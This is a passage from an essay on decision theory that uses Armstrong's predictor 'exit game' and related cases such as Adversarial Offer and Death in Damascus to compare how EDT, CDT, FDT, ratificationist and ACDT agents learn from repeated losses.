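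Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT doesn't consider acts of probability zero. They credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing in 1977 that someone who can give such an agent extreme beliefs about itself can make it do anything. A player certain that it will say "one" would never consider leaving, even after a thousand losses.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on their paper, denies that EDT has this consequence. The consequence would follow only if the value of an act with probability zero were undefined and any number counted as greater than an undefined value. He points out that many people have argued against the first claim, and he sees no reason to believe the second. This seems a fair defence of EDT, but the player still needs a conditional probability that it can't calculate by division. Huttegger notes a related debate about whether agents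 can meaningfully assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating.

EDT can also go wrong because of very small probabilities. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had struck her, so if she follows EDT, she takes the $1 and thereby makes her belief true.

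Something similar could draw an EDT player back into the exit game. Suppose a player, after three losses, leaves 999 times in 1,000 and says a word only when it malfunctions. A predictor who always forecasts "leave" at that point is right 99.9% of the time, but whenever the player says a word, the predictor is wrong and the player wins 3. If the player realised this, it would want to speak, and a good predictor would soon foresee that. So the player needs to know the predictor's accuracy for each word, not just its overall accuracy. Its evidence about that comes from earlier rounds, when saying a word was not unusual.

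A wrong estimate for a neglected act can also last indefinitely. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) describes how this happens to an agent that takes its beliefs from a kind of internal betting market. A wealthy trader bets that a certain option would turn out badly if the agent chose it. The price falls and the agent avoids the option, so the bet is never settled and the trader can repeat it every round. The post's remedy applies to agents that choose between several models of their situation. It multiplies the error in each conditional estimate by the probability of that choice, so estimates for choices the agent almost never makes count for very little. Reinforcement learners more often rely on exploration, which means sometimes trying neglected acts anyway.

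Soon after publishing a case for EDT, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought this difficulty serious enough to need a second post, *EDT vs CDT 2*. EDT can involve conditioning on the impossible, which Christiano (2018) calls an "important argument in favor of CDT". CDT avoids this because a CDT agent can imagine setting the act from outside, however unlikely the act is.

### How FDT leaves

An FDT player treats the predictor's model as another instance of its own decision procedure, so it also values each word at 3 − 4q. If it knows q is above 3/4, it leaves in the first round, before losing anything.

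An FDT player also judges its losses differently from a CDT player. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* argues that what would have happened if one had chosen otherwise, and what will happen if one chooses a certain way, both depend on what follows if the procedure gives a certain output for that problem. So an FDT player who lost with "one" thinks the predictor would probably have foreseen "zero" too, and doesn't conclude that "zero" would have won. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same view of Death in Damascus. The man who meets Death in Aleppo shouldn't think he would have lived if he had stayed in Damascus, because Death's appointment book would then have listed Damascus.

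Schwarz asks whether, when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, we may hold fixed its answers to other problems. This matters for repeated games. Each round of the exit game is a slightly different problem, because the player has one more past loss. If the player supposes that it says "one" in this round only and leaves in the next, playing against a 99% predictor is worth −0.96. If it supposes that it says "one" in all later rounds too, playing is worth −96. Both values are negative, and they would change sign at the same accuracy, so the player leaves either way.

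### What an FDT player can learn from losing

All this assumes that the player knows how the forecast depends on its procedure. If the player is unsure, losses can help somewhat. Suppose it gives equal probability to two possibilities: the opponent models its reasoning with 99% accuracy, or the opponent guesses at random. The expected value of a round is then 0.5 × (−0.96) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.02, so the player plays. After one loss, the probability that the opponent is modelling its reasoning rises to about 0.66. The expected value of another round falls to about −0.30, so the player leaves.

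The difficulty comes with a predictor who only tests for a gene that gives some people a slight taste for saying "one" and others for saying "zero", without guessing or modeling anyone's reasoning. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standards, this gene is like the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. It doesn't depend on the output of anyone's procedure, so an FDT player should hold the forecast fixed and play, as a CDT player does. If the FDT player thinks both forecasts are equally likely, its taste breaks the tie, and it loses. It could keep playing and losing for as long as a CDT player.

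Such a player would have to be unaware of its own taste, since otherwise it could say the other word and win. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that this kind of ignorance makes the smoking case contrived. Still, an FDT player would see the same run of losses against the gene tester as against a predictor who modelled its reasoning. It should leave in one case and stay in the other, but it can't tell from the losses alone which case it is in. An EDT player leaves in both cases, so it doesn't need to know.

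Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent could find out, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework is adequate. They give two reasons for optimism. An FDT agent only has to understand narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change if the procedure's output changed, rather than impossible suppositions in general. And people already have some ability to notice when others are predicting them, so workable rules of thumb must exist. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the problem has a solution, but a player can't use them to work out what to conclude from five losses.

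Schwarz is less optimistic about the suppositions themselves. If FDT returns "leave", then supposing that it returns "one" is supposing a mathematical falsehood. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, for example that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT returned "one", the forecast would be "one", and it would also be "zero". Yudkowsky and Soares need a different standard, and Schwarz knows of no good model for one.

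The worry predates FDT. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) asked what to do if nobody ever finds a satisfactory account of what would follow if a computation had a different output. One option they consider is building a system that works out which decision theory its designers would have wanted. They point out that the designers would first have to trust the system to make that decision well, and that an agent with a poor decision theory won't necessarily modify itself to use a good one.

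Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is an ordinary claim that could be true or false, and a player could find evidence about it by watching how agents of each kind fare. But "one"-sayers lose to the gene tester just as often as they lose to a predictor who models their reasoning. A player who learned only from records of how agents fare would have the same data as an EDT player, and would still need another way to tell the two predictors apart.

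## Can the player escape by being unpredictable?

A player with a coin can toss it to choose a word, saying "zero" on heads and "one" on tails. If the predictor can't foresee the toss, either forecast will be wrong half the time, so the predictor does no better than by guessing. Each round is then worth 1, and playing until the first win is worth 2, which a player who leaves gives up.

The coin can be biased, as long as neither side comes up 75% of the time or more. If it lands on "one" 70% of the time and the predictor knows this, the best forecast is always "one", which is right 70% of the time. A round is then still worth 3 − 4 × 0.7 = 0.2.

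Armstrong assumes a perfect or nearly perfect predictor, which amounts to assuming that the player has no coin the predictor can't foresee. Without that assumption, one might object that the exit game is impossible, because nobody can predict a player with such a coin with 99% accuracy. But the player may not know whether the predictor can foresee its coin. Suppose an EDT player is 95% sure that the predictor can't, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it foresees the toss with 99% accuracy. The player starts tossing. After four losses in a row, another toss is still worth about 0.12, but after five it is worth about −0.21, so the player leaves.

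### Who would toss the coin?

At 99% accuracy, an EDT player assigns an expected value of −0.96 to choosing either word, 0 to leaving and 1 to tossing a safe coin, so it strictly prefers to toss. An FDT player also prefers to toss, because a predictor who models its reasoning can learn that it will toss the coin but not how the coin will land.

A CDT player sees no advantage in tossing. Its value for the coin is the average of its values for the two words:

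½(4p − 1) + ½(3 − 4p) = 1

The better word is always worth at least 1, so the coin never beats it and ties with it only when p is exactly one half. A player who thinks one forecast is more likely than the other will not toss the coin.

When options tie, CDT permits flipping a coin but doesn't require it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent could follow CDT and settle ties alphabetically. In the exit game, such an agent says "one" whenever it is indifferent, which is easy to predict. A small difference in payoff can also remove a tie. If one of the two boxes in Adversarial Offer always held an extra cent, a CDT buyer might not be indifferent between them.

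The coin therefore doesn't solve the problem for CDT as its founders stated it. A CDT player who happens to toss it may win, but the theory gives the player no reason to toss it.

A causalist who requires choices to be ratifiable has a better answer. A buyer who knows that he will toss a coin between the boxes expects each of them to hold money half the time. Neither box looks better than the other, and both look better than refusing, so tossing still looks best once he has decided on it. Without a coin, none of his options passes that test. (Learners that mix their actions can settle on the same even odds.)

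### How accurate must the seller be?

Someone might also defend CDT by claiming that good predictors of CDT agents can't exist. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller can profit from any edge over guessing if she puts the right amount in the boxes. To find that amount, suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + e and puts X dollars in each box she expects the buyer not to take.

A CDT buyer values the better box at X/2 or more, so he will want it at $1 whenever X is above $2. The box he buys actually holds money with probability 1/2 − e, so the seller pays out (1/2 − e)X on average. She profits if this is below $1, which means X is below 2/(1 − 2e) dollars. She can therefore make money from him on average by choosing any X between $2 and 2/(1 − 2e) dollars.

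The same calculation works for the exit game if we let the prize vary and keep the loss at 1. A CDT player is sure to play if the prize is above 1, and loses on average if the prize is below q/(1 − q).

| Accuracy | Money per box in Adversarial Offer | Prize in the exit game |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2 to $2.04 | 1 to 1.04 |
| 55% | $2 to $2.22 | 1 to 1.22 |
| 75% | $2 to $4 | 1 to 3 |
| 90% | $2 to $10 | 1 to 9 |

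Armstrong's prize of 3 is so generous that only a predictor who is right more than 75% of the time can profit. With a smaller prize, a much less accurate predictor could profit. The CDT player has to be completely unpredictable to be safe from every version of the game.

But there is less to gain when the predictor is weaker. The seller's average profit per sale is always less than 2e dollars, which is two cents at 51% accuracy.

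### Predicting or punishing the toss

The seller may not know how the coin will land, but she may well foresee that the buyer will toss one, and she could then leave both boxes empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this leaves the ratificationist with no ratifiable option. A buyer who knows he will toss expects empty boxes and would rather buy nothing, so tossing is not ratifiable, and refusing to buy is still not ratifiable either.

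However, this version doesn't reliably take money from an ordinary CDT buyer. He may suspect that she expected a toss and left both boxes empty, and so keep his dollar.

To make sure of the sale, the seller can watch him and empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so by CDT's reasoning, buying by coin toss would lose him about $1. He therefore picks a box himself, as in the original case, and loses $0.25 on average.

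A causalist may reply that nobody can see whether a buyer is randomising in his head. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason why detecting this should be less realistic than predicting his choice. They also sketch a scheme that doesn't require detecting it, in which the seller promises more money to offset the buyer's suspicion that the boxes are empty. For example, if he thinks there is an 80% chance that both boxes are empty, he must still give one of them at least a 10% chance of being full, and a promise of more than $10 will tempt him. She profits as long as the box he takes seldom contains that sum.

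Commenters in a forum discussion of Adversarial Offer disagreed about whether it is fair for a predictor to punish an agent for randomizing. One argued that a predictor should be allowed only to foresee what the agent does or to sample from its possible choices, because punishing the use of a coin is like punishing the use of a particular decision theory. Oesterheld answered that the probabilities an agent gives to each act are part of its behaviour, unlike its decision theory. His distinction seems sound, but the objection still has some force against the version of Adversarial Offer with a watchful seller, since she has added a penalty for the one method that would have beaten her. Armstrong's rules contain no such penalty, so a coin that the predictor can't foresee works in his game.

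Some agents cannot randomize. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can run the program and see which box it picks. A causalist could insist that following CDT requires being unpredictable, but would then have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

The program could still be unpredictable to the seller if it received something the seller lacks, such as a secret starting number for a generator of random-looking digits. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, study a game in which two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. They observe that a player can easily avoid losing by randomising, but that noticing when an opponent's moves aren't random can be arbitrarily hard. A good generator may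 therefore be as safe as tossing a coin against a predictor who doesn't know the starting number, but it offers no protection against one who does.

### Can a persistent player outrun the predictor?

One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a player could escape without randomness. The commenter argued that the player changes as it thinks about its losses, so the predictor's model of it should become outdated, and a player who kept trying would eventually beat the predictor.

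A player might count the past forecasts and say whichever word has been forecast less often, choosing "one" when the counts are equal. A predictor who knows this rule and keeps the same count correctly forecasts "one" in the first round. "One" is now ahead, so the player says "zero" in the second round, and the predictor forecasts that too. The counts are then equal again, so the player returns to "one". The player switches words after every round and always loses. A more elaborate rule wouldn't help, provided the predictor can run it on the same record.

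The commenter is right only if the predictor's model falls behind the player's changes, or the player models the predictor better than the predictor models the player. They can't both predict each other perfectly, because the player wants to differ from the forecast and the predictor wants the forecast to match the word.

Machines from the 1950s show what happens when neither side has a perfect model. At Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine that played matching pennies. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both in software and explained how they worked in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*. Each machine sorted the state of play into eight situations, according to who had won each of the last two rounds and whether the player it was tracking had repeated or switched their choice between those rounds.

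Hagelbarger's machine tracked its own play. For each situation, it counted how often repeating or switching would have won, and it played at random in any situation where it had lost the last two times. Shannon's machine used about half as many relays and tracked its opponent. If the opponent had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted the same thing again. Otherwise it guessed.

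When the two machines played several thousand games against each other, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. The software versions gave nearly the same result, averaging 55.8 to 44.2 over 100 rounds. Breazu and colleagues then wrote a predictor that searches the whole history of the match for repeated patterns. Over 200 rounds it beat Shannon's machine by 113.7 to 86.3 on average and won all ten matches, although it trailed in three of them after 50 rounds.

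In these matches, playing longer helped only the machine with the better model. Hagelbarger's machine was ahead of Shannon's in three of the ten matches after 50 rounds, but after 200 rounds it had lost all ten.

Even a player with the better model may win too late to profit from the exit game. A win ends the game, so a player who wins in round n finishes with 4 − n. It must win within three rounds to profit and within four to break even. A player who needs 50 rounds to work out the predictor will finish with −46.

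### How predictable are people?

Most people don't carry a coin, and they are bad at choosing randomly without one. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting its opponents' moves from their past ones. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that weren't draws. Its opponents were visitors to the site, who probably had nothing at stake.

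Shannon's machine needed very little information to do well against people. A player moved a lever left or right, and the machine scored a point if it had guessed the direction. Shannon explained in a 1953 memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), that the machine looks for patterns in its opponent's behaviour and remembers them. According to a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone, the machine had 16 bits of memory and "beat all comers". That claim is anecdotal and comes without a score, but Hagelbarger recorded the results of his own machine, which won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%. The edge is small, but guessing at random would almost never produce it over so many plays.

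In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) tested a newer algorithm on 30 volunteers, who each played matching pennies against it repeatedly. The algorithm models people as reasoning at different levels. A player at the simplest level expects the opponent to repeat its last choice, a player at the next level expects the opponent to reason like the simplest player, and so on. During the match, the algorithm estimates how each person moves between these levels after a win and after a loss, and uses this to predict their next choice.

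The machine beat 27 of the 30 volunteers. If every match had been a toss-up, the chance of at least that many wins would have been about four in a million. But a small edge wins most matches if they are long enough. A machine that is right 55% of the time would beat about nine people in ten over 200 rounds, so the result doesn't show that the volunteers were easy to predict.

The largest dataset comes from physics. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, needed unpredictable settings for experiments on pairs of particles, and recruited about 100,000 people to supply them through an online game. The players typed 97,347,490 zeros and ones, as fast as they could, while an algorithm tried to predict each one. Their scores depended on how well the algorithm did, which gave them a reason to be unpredictable. They still typed zero 52.4% of the time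 and switched from one digit to the other 64.1% of the time, so a predictor that always expected a switch would have been right nearly two-thirds of the time.

If all these people had chosen by flipping a coin, predictors would have done no better than chance against them. *Mind Reader*, a student project by Satat, combined 26 prediction methods in one program and tested it against a computer that chose at random. After 997 rounds, the program's error rate was 50%.

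These accuracies are far below the 99% in our exit game, and below the 75% at which a prize of 3 stops being worth playing for. Someone playing the exit game against Hagelbarger's machine could expect to gain about 1.86 by playing until they won, even without a coin, and would be wrong to leave after three losses. If the prize were 1.1 instead, a CDT player who thought both forecasts equally likely would value each round at 0.05 and play. Against a machine that was right 53.3% of the time, that player would lose about 0.04 per game on average, while a player with a coin would gain 0.1.

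## Is the failure to learn in the decision theory or in the agent's picture of the world?

Armstrong complains that CDT's followers can't learn from their losses. One commenter on his post replied that this couldn't be true of any decision theory. The commenter argued that a decision theory takes a model of the world and returns an act. Building the model from experience is a separate job, which an agent may do well or badly whatever theory it follows. So if a player never learns that the predictor can foresee its words, the problem is how the player builds its model.

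The commenter proposed a test that removes the payoffs and asks any agent to name the word the predictor has not forecast, while telling it that the predictor will have foreseen its answer. The agent can't do it, because each answer becomes a reason to give the other one. Since nothing is at stake, the agent's decision theory can't be the cause.

Another commenter held that the CDT player's model is accurate but that the player distorts it when evaluating its acts. The player knows that its word and the forecast are correlated, but ignores the correlation when it calculates the value of saying each word.

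A recent formal treatment helps to separate these claims. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes an agent by two variables: D is the decision theory it follows, and M is its own model of the world. For an agent whose model is m, the definitions are:

D = EDT: choose the act a with the highest E(U | A = a; m)

D = CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(U(a); m)

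E(U | A = a; m) is the utility the agent expects given that it does a. E(U(a); m) is the utility it expects if something outside it sets the act to a. Neither definition covers how the agent got the model m, so the first commenter was right that learning the model is a separate task.

We can also hold M fixed and vary D. Suppose two players share a model in which the predictor is 99% accurate and both forecasts are equally likely. The EDT player values "one" at −0.96 and leaves, while the CDT player values it at 1 and stays. Since they share a model, the difference must come from their decision theories.

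The commenter's conclusion therefore also requires that a decision theory use everything relevant in the model. But the causal values of the two words don't depend on the accuracy q, so a CDT player can learn q and still have no use for it. The test without payoffs doesn't change this. It correctly shows that nobody can name a word they expect the predictor to have missed, but an EDT player treats that fact as a reason to leave.

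Some causalists would answer that q does matter, because a player who notices which word it is about to say can use q to work out the likely forecast. They developed this idea for a different case.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the story of Death in Damascus into decision theory in 1978, and Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, retells it in their words. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they were to meet in Aleppo.

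In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book written weeks ago on the basis of highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. The man knows all this and has to choose a city.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, works through the case with survival worth 10 and death worth 0. The man starts out 60% confident that the book says Damascus, so going to Aleppo has a causal value of 6 and going to Damascus has a value of 4. He sets off for Aleppo. But as he becomes surer that he is going there, he also becomes surer that the book says Aleppo. If the book is practically never wrong, the causal value of going to a city is about

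10 × (1 − the probability that he goes there)

When he is 70% sure of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth only 3 and Damascus is worth 7. If he switches to Damascus, its value falls in the same way.

Fusco points out that this also happens in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't affect the choice there. As an agent becomes more confident that it will take both boxes, it expects less money from either option, but it still expects $1,000 more from taking both.

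### Deliberating about the exit game

In 1990 the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a general account of how such an agent should deliberate. The agent calculates the causal value of each act, then averages these values, weighting each by how likely it thinks it is to perform that act. It slightly raises the probability of acts worth more than the average and lowers the probability of acts worth less. It then revises its probabilities for the prediction to fit the new probabilities of its acts, and repeats the calculation until it has no reason to change anything.

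Causalists disagree about whether this changes their theory. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Ordinary CDT fails this requirement in unstable cases, so the paper develops "deliberational decision theory". James Joyce argued in 2012 that CDT needs no amendment, since it already tells agents to act on their best information about what their acts will cause. Armendt agrees that a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs an agent has at the time, including beliefs about what it is about to do.

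According to Armendt, the man in Death in Damascus is sure to end up giving each city a probability of one half if he changes his mind gradually and continuously. If he changes it in jumps, he may swing back and forth, but he will still settle down if the jumps shrink in a suitable way.

We can run the same procedure on the exit game. For simplicity, we assume that the predictor is perfect and that a player who speaks when the predictor has forecast "leave" wins 3. The player begins 90% sure it will say "one". At each revision, it adds a tenth of each option's advantage over the average to that option's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

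| Revisions | Says "one" | Says "zero" | Leaves | Value of "one" | Value of "zero" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% | −0.60 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 68.4% | 29.5% | 2.1% | 0.26 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 61.6% | 36.5% | 1.9% | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 57.8% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| In the end | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Leaving is worth 0 throughout. Its probability rises slightly at first because the player's initial plan is worth −0.28 on average. After one revision the average is above 0, and the probability of leaving dwindles. The player could not have settled on a plan that gives leaving any probability, because at least one word is always worth 1 or more, which gives the player a reason to shift probability from leaving to a word.

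The first commenter had instead predicted that the player would plan to say "one", realise that the predictor foresaw this, switch to "zero", realise the same thing again, and finally walk away because the forecast is impossible to compute. But this player keeps switching only because it jumps from certainty about one word to certainty about the other. A player who can be half sure finds a stable answer. Even a player who kept jumping would have no reason to leave, since at every moment it would think one of the words almost certain to win. To avoid the effort of thinking, it could just say a word.

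The commenter later conceded that Armstrong's argument works against conventional CDT, but maintained that it fails against a version like Joyce's, which copes with Death in Damascus. But the player can leave the game, whereas the man in Death in Damascus has no safe city, so an even chance of survival may be the best he can hope for.

The accuracy q does play a part in this deliberation, but it drops out at the end. If the player considers only the two words and thinks it will say "one" with probability x, its probability for a forecast of "zero" is

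p = q(1 − x) + (1 − q)x

When x is one half, p is one half for any value of q. A player who has lost fifty times responds more strongly to its own inclinations than a beginner does, but it settles at the same point and keeps playing.

The player who deliberates in this way still expects to lose, like the CDT player who doesn't. Armendt describes choosing at this point as breaking a tie, or "picking". If the predictor can foresee how the player breaks ties, the player is wrong to think the odds are even.

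### Why a second word matters

Deliberation can make a safe option more attractive in other cases. Armendt discusses one such case, which Andy Egan published in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but she knows of a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Since she doesn't expect to shoot, she thinks she probably lacks the lesion, so CDT favours shooting. Egan considers shooting plainly irrational.

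Armendt replies that Egan applies advice suited to Mary's earlier beliefs to her later ones. Once she is inclined to shoot, she has reason to think that she has the lesion and will miss, and CDT then favours not shooting. As she becomes more inclined to shoot, the value of shooting falls until she thinks a hit and a miss equally likely. Shooting is then worth 0, the same as not shooting.

The exit game would work similarly if it had only one word. Suppose the player can say "one" or leave, and the predictor is 99% accurate at predicting which. The causal value of saying "one" falls to 0 when the player is about 76% sure that it will say it, so deliberation stops there. If the accuracy were below 75%, the player would become certain that it will play. Losses that raised its estimate of the accuracy past 75% would therefore make it less inclined to play, as they should. With two words, any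 evidence against saying "one" is equally strong evidence for saying "zero", so it doesn't make leaving more attractive.

A deliberating CDT agent's record can also affect its choice. Fusco describes someone who has collected $10 a month in Hoboken for years from a friend who predicts her movements. She now learns that the friend leaves $10 in Hoboken if the friend predicts she will go there, but $15 in Secaucus if the friend predicts she will go to Secaucus. Because of her habit, she is 75% sure she will go to Hoboken, so her expected payoff is $7.50 there and $3.75 in Secaucus. Skyrms's procedure therefore takes her to Hoboken again. Her experience decides the outcome, though it costs her $5. Fusco prefers a version of CDT that would let the agent temporarily accept a worse outlook during deliberation to reach a better one.

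### Ratifiability as a rule

One can also turn the end point of deliberation into a rule that permits only ratifiable choices, meaning those that still look best once the agent knows it has made them. The rule is attractive because it excludes choices that give the agent a reason to abandon them. For example, a man who settles on Aleppo thereby gains a reason to stay in Damascus, so something seems wrong with settling on Aleppo.

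Here is how the options in the exit game do against a 99% accurate predictor that can't foresee a coin toss. We assume the predictor's mistakes when the player leaves are split equally between the two words.

| What the player knows it will do | Value of "one" | Value of "zero" | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "one" | −0.96 | 2.96 | 0 |
| Say "zero" | 2.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Leave | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0 |
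| Toss a fair coin between the words | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in Adversarial Offer, only the coin is ratifiable, and a player without one can't satisfy the rule. (Whole policies can be ratifiable too, and learning agents may settle on them.)

How much this counts against the rule depends on whether it is fair to deny the player a coin. Armendt mentions Paul Weirich's version of Death in Damascus, in which Death would know if the man left his choice to chance and would then hunt him down wherever he was. Armendt regards such penalties as a restriction imposed from outside the agent. But he also warns against "solving" a problem by adding options to it, and that warning applies to a causalist who gives the player a coin that Armstrong didn't provide.

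Without a coin, the rule gives the player no more reason to leave than to stay. A causalist could say that the player faces a dilemma in which every choice is irrational. That may be correct, but it doesn't help the player, who has to choose and can tell that only one option carries no risk of loss.

Arntzenius tentatively treats a "mixed decision" as a state of mind in which the agent ends its deliberation assigning probabilities to its own acts, so a player needs no coin to make one. He admits this is an odd view, because decision theory would then assess what the agent believes about its acts instead of the acts themselves. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively defends Joyce's version.

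The exit game shows how much the odd view gives up. By Arntzenius's standard, the player may be in a rational state of mind when it is evenly divided between the words. But once it says "one", it wishes it had said "zero", even before the predictor announces anything, and it could have foreseen this. Still, avoiding regret isn't a reason to leave, since leaving isn't ratifiable.

### Is a choice an intervention?

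A different proposal treats the disagreement between EDT and CDT as a disagreement about the world. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the debate is misplaced. They suggested that both sides can calculate expected utility with conditional probabilities. In their view, the dispute is about whether to condition on an event or on an intervention, in the causal-graph sense, that brings the event about. Hitchcock extended the proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*.

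In the exit game, a player who conditions on saying "one" calculates the EDT value of −0.96, and a player who conditions on an intervention that makes it say "one" calculates the CDT value of 1. On this view, both players use the same rule and differ only in whether they treat their own words as interventions.

If it is a factual question whether the player's choices are interventions, experience can provide evidence about it. Suppose that a coin hidden from the predictor picks the word in some rounds, the player picks it in the others, and play continues after a win. If the player's choices were interventions, it would win equally often in both kinds of round. If it instead finds that it wins half of the rounds the coin decides but only one in a hundred of the rounds it decides itself, it has excellent evidence that its choices are not interventions.

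The losses in the ordinary game also support the first commenter. Suppose a player is initially 99% sure that its words are interventions, in which case it has an even chance of winning each round. If they are not, it thinks the predictor matches it 99% of the time. A round is worth 1 to the player in the first case and −0.96 in the second. Weighted by the player's updated probabilities, a round is still worth about 0.26 after six straight losses, but after the seventh it is worth about −0.07 and the player leaves. The player responds sensibly to the evidence, since it stayed because of a false belief and left when it corrected that belief.

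However, few causalists hold the belief this player abandoned, and in the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz argues that they don't need it. Perhaps an agent's disposition completely determines what it does, and the predictor errs only because she can't observe the disposition perfectly. Then nothing intervenes on the act. The agent still has a choice to make, as a robot does, and a decision theory should be able to recommend an option.

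Even when something occasionally breaks the link between an agent's disposition and its act, it may not be anything the agent does. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the muscles that sometimes make an agent take one box. These count as interventions in the technical sense, but an agent deciding what to do has little reason to ask what would happen if its muscles twitched.

Schwarz also explains a problem that he credits to the philosopher Reuben Stern. Suppose an agent is undecided between two hypotheses. According to one, an intervention and a certain outcome each have a 90% chance of occurring, and according to the other, each has a 10% chance. Both hypotheses treat the intervention and the outcome as independent. The agent gives the outcome a probability of 0.5, but given the intervention, the probability is

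0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The intervention is evidence for the first hypothesis, and the first hypothesis makes the outcome likely. So an agent that conditions on interventions can still act on a correlation it knows isn't causal, which causalists wanted to avoid.

Stern's remedy is to calculate the value of an act separately under each causal hypothesis, K, and weight the results by the agent's present confidence in each:

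EU(A) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_O P(O | do(A), K) × V(O)

Here O ranges over the outcomes and V(O) is the value of each. Since P(K) doesn't depend on the act, the agent can't treat its act as evidence for a hypothesis. Schwarz observes that this makes the "do" unnecessary. In the exit game, the two hypotheses can be that the forecast is "zero" and that it is "one". Saying "one" is then worth 4p − 1, as before. The player has assumed nothing about whether its word is an intervention, so the trial with the hidden coin can't refute anything it assumed.

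This leads to the best argument that causal reasoning is part of what choosing means. As Fusco points out, owning a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but buying one leaves you poorer. No survey of rich Rolex owners could show that you should buy one to become rich. A causalist can likewise argue that a thousand losses prove that the player's words match the forecasts, which the player already believed, but are no evidence about what either word would cause.

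I think this is the better account of what causalists believe, but it deprives them of the first commenter's defence. If CDT includes the belief that one's choices are interventions, losing can refute that belief, and a player who gives it up will value the words as an EDT player does. Otherwise, the player's picture of the world may be entirely accurate, and the player stays in the game because of the theory.

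A CDT player could still leave for a causal reason if it came to believe that its word influences the forecast. Another commenter on Armstrong's post thought the player need only assume that the predictor cheats by changing the forecast after hearing the word. Armstrong's rules exclude cheating, so the assumption would be false, but each loss would make it more credible, and the player would leave. Armstrong's own repair of CDT also lets the player add an arrow from word to forecast, but without assuming that anyone cheats.

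## Can an agent learn from experience which causal graph is right?

A CDT player would leave the exit game if it came to believe that its word influences the forecast, so it matters whether it can learn this from losing. CDT leaves that question open because it has no rule for finding the causal graph, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls it underspecified for this reason. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) sets out a natural order of work: learn the structure of the graph from data, then the size of each effect, then a policy. But it notes that most existing work assumes detailed prior knowledge or a strong causal model. Armstrong's ACDT, short for "(a)causal decision theory", is an attempt to include the first step.

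### How ACDT works

The agent starts from an ordinary causal graph, which in the exit game is one where the player's disposition influences both the word and the forecast.

The agent first cuts the arrows into its own decision, as a CDT agent does, though it keeps anything it has already learned from them. It then considers adding an arrow from its decision to each of the other nodes, which gives it several candidate graphs. In one, the word influences only the payoff. In another, it also influences the forecast. In a third, it influences the disposition, which influences the forecast. The agent favours the graphs that best predict its experience. Finally, it chooses the act with the best effects, as CDT recommends, but it uses the learned graph to work out those effects.

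In the exit game, the agent leaves once it has concluded that its word causes the forecast. Intervening on the word then changes the forecast too, so either word is worth −0.96 against a 99% predictor. Armstrong also expects the agent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an identical copy of itself, once it has noticed that the two always do the same thing.

Armstrong admits that the extra arrows may seem gratuitous, but says that cutting the arrows into the decision was gratuitous too. He argues that we learned about causation from experience and would view it differently if we often met predictors. One commenter on *ACDT* imagined a world that works like a film plot, where every minor skill you pick up turns out to be useful later. People there would probably not develop our idea of causes.

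Another commenter asked why the agent should doubt its causal graph rather than its decision theory, since it could try several theories and keep whichever earns the most. The same commenter warned that learning from rewards is risky because a predictor could pay people for believing that 19 + 2 = 20. ACDT is less exposed to this problem because it scores graphs by how well they predict, not by how much the agent earns.

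### How many losses it takes

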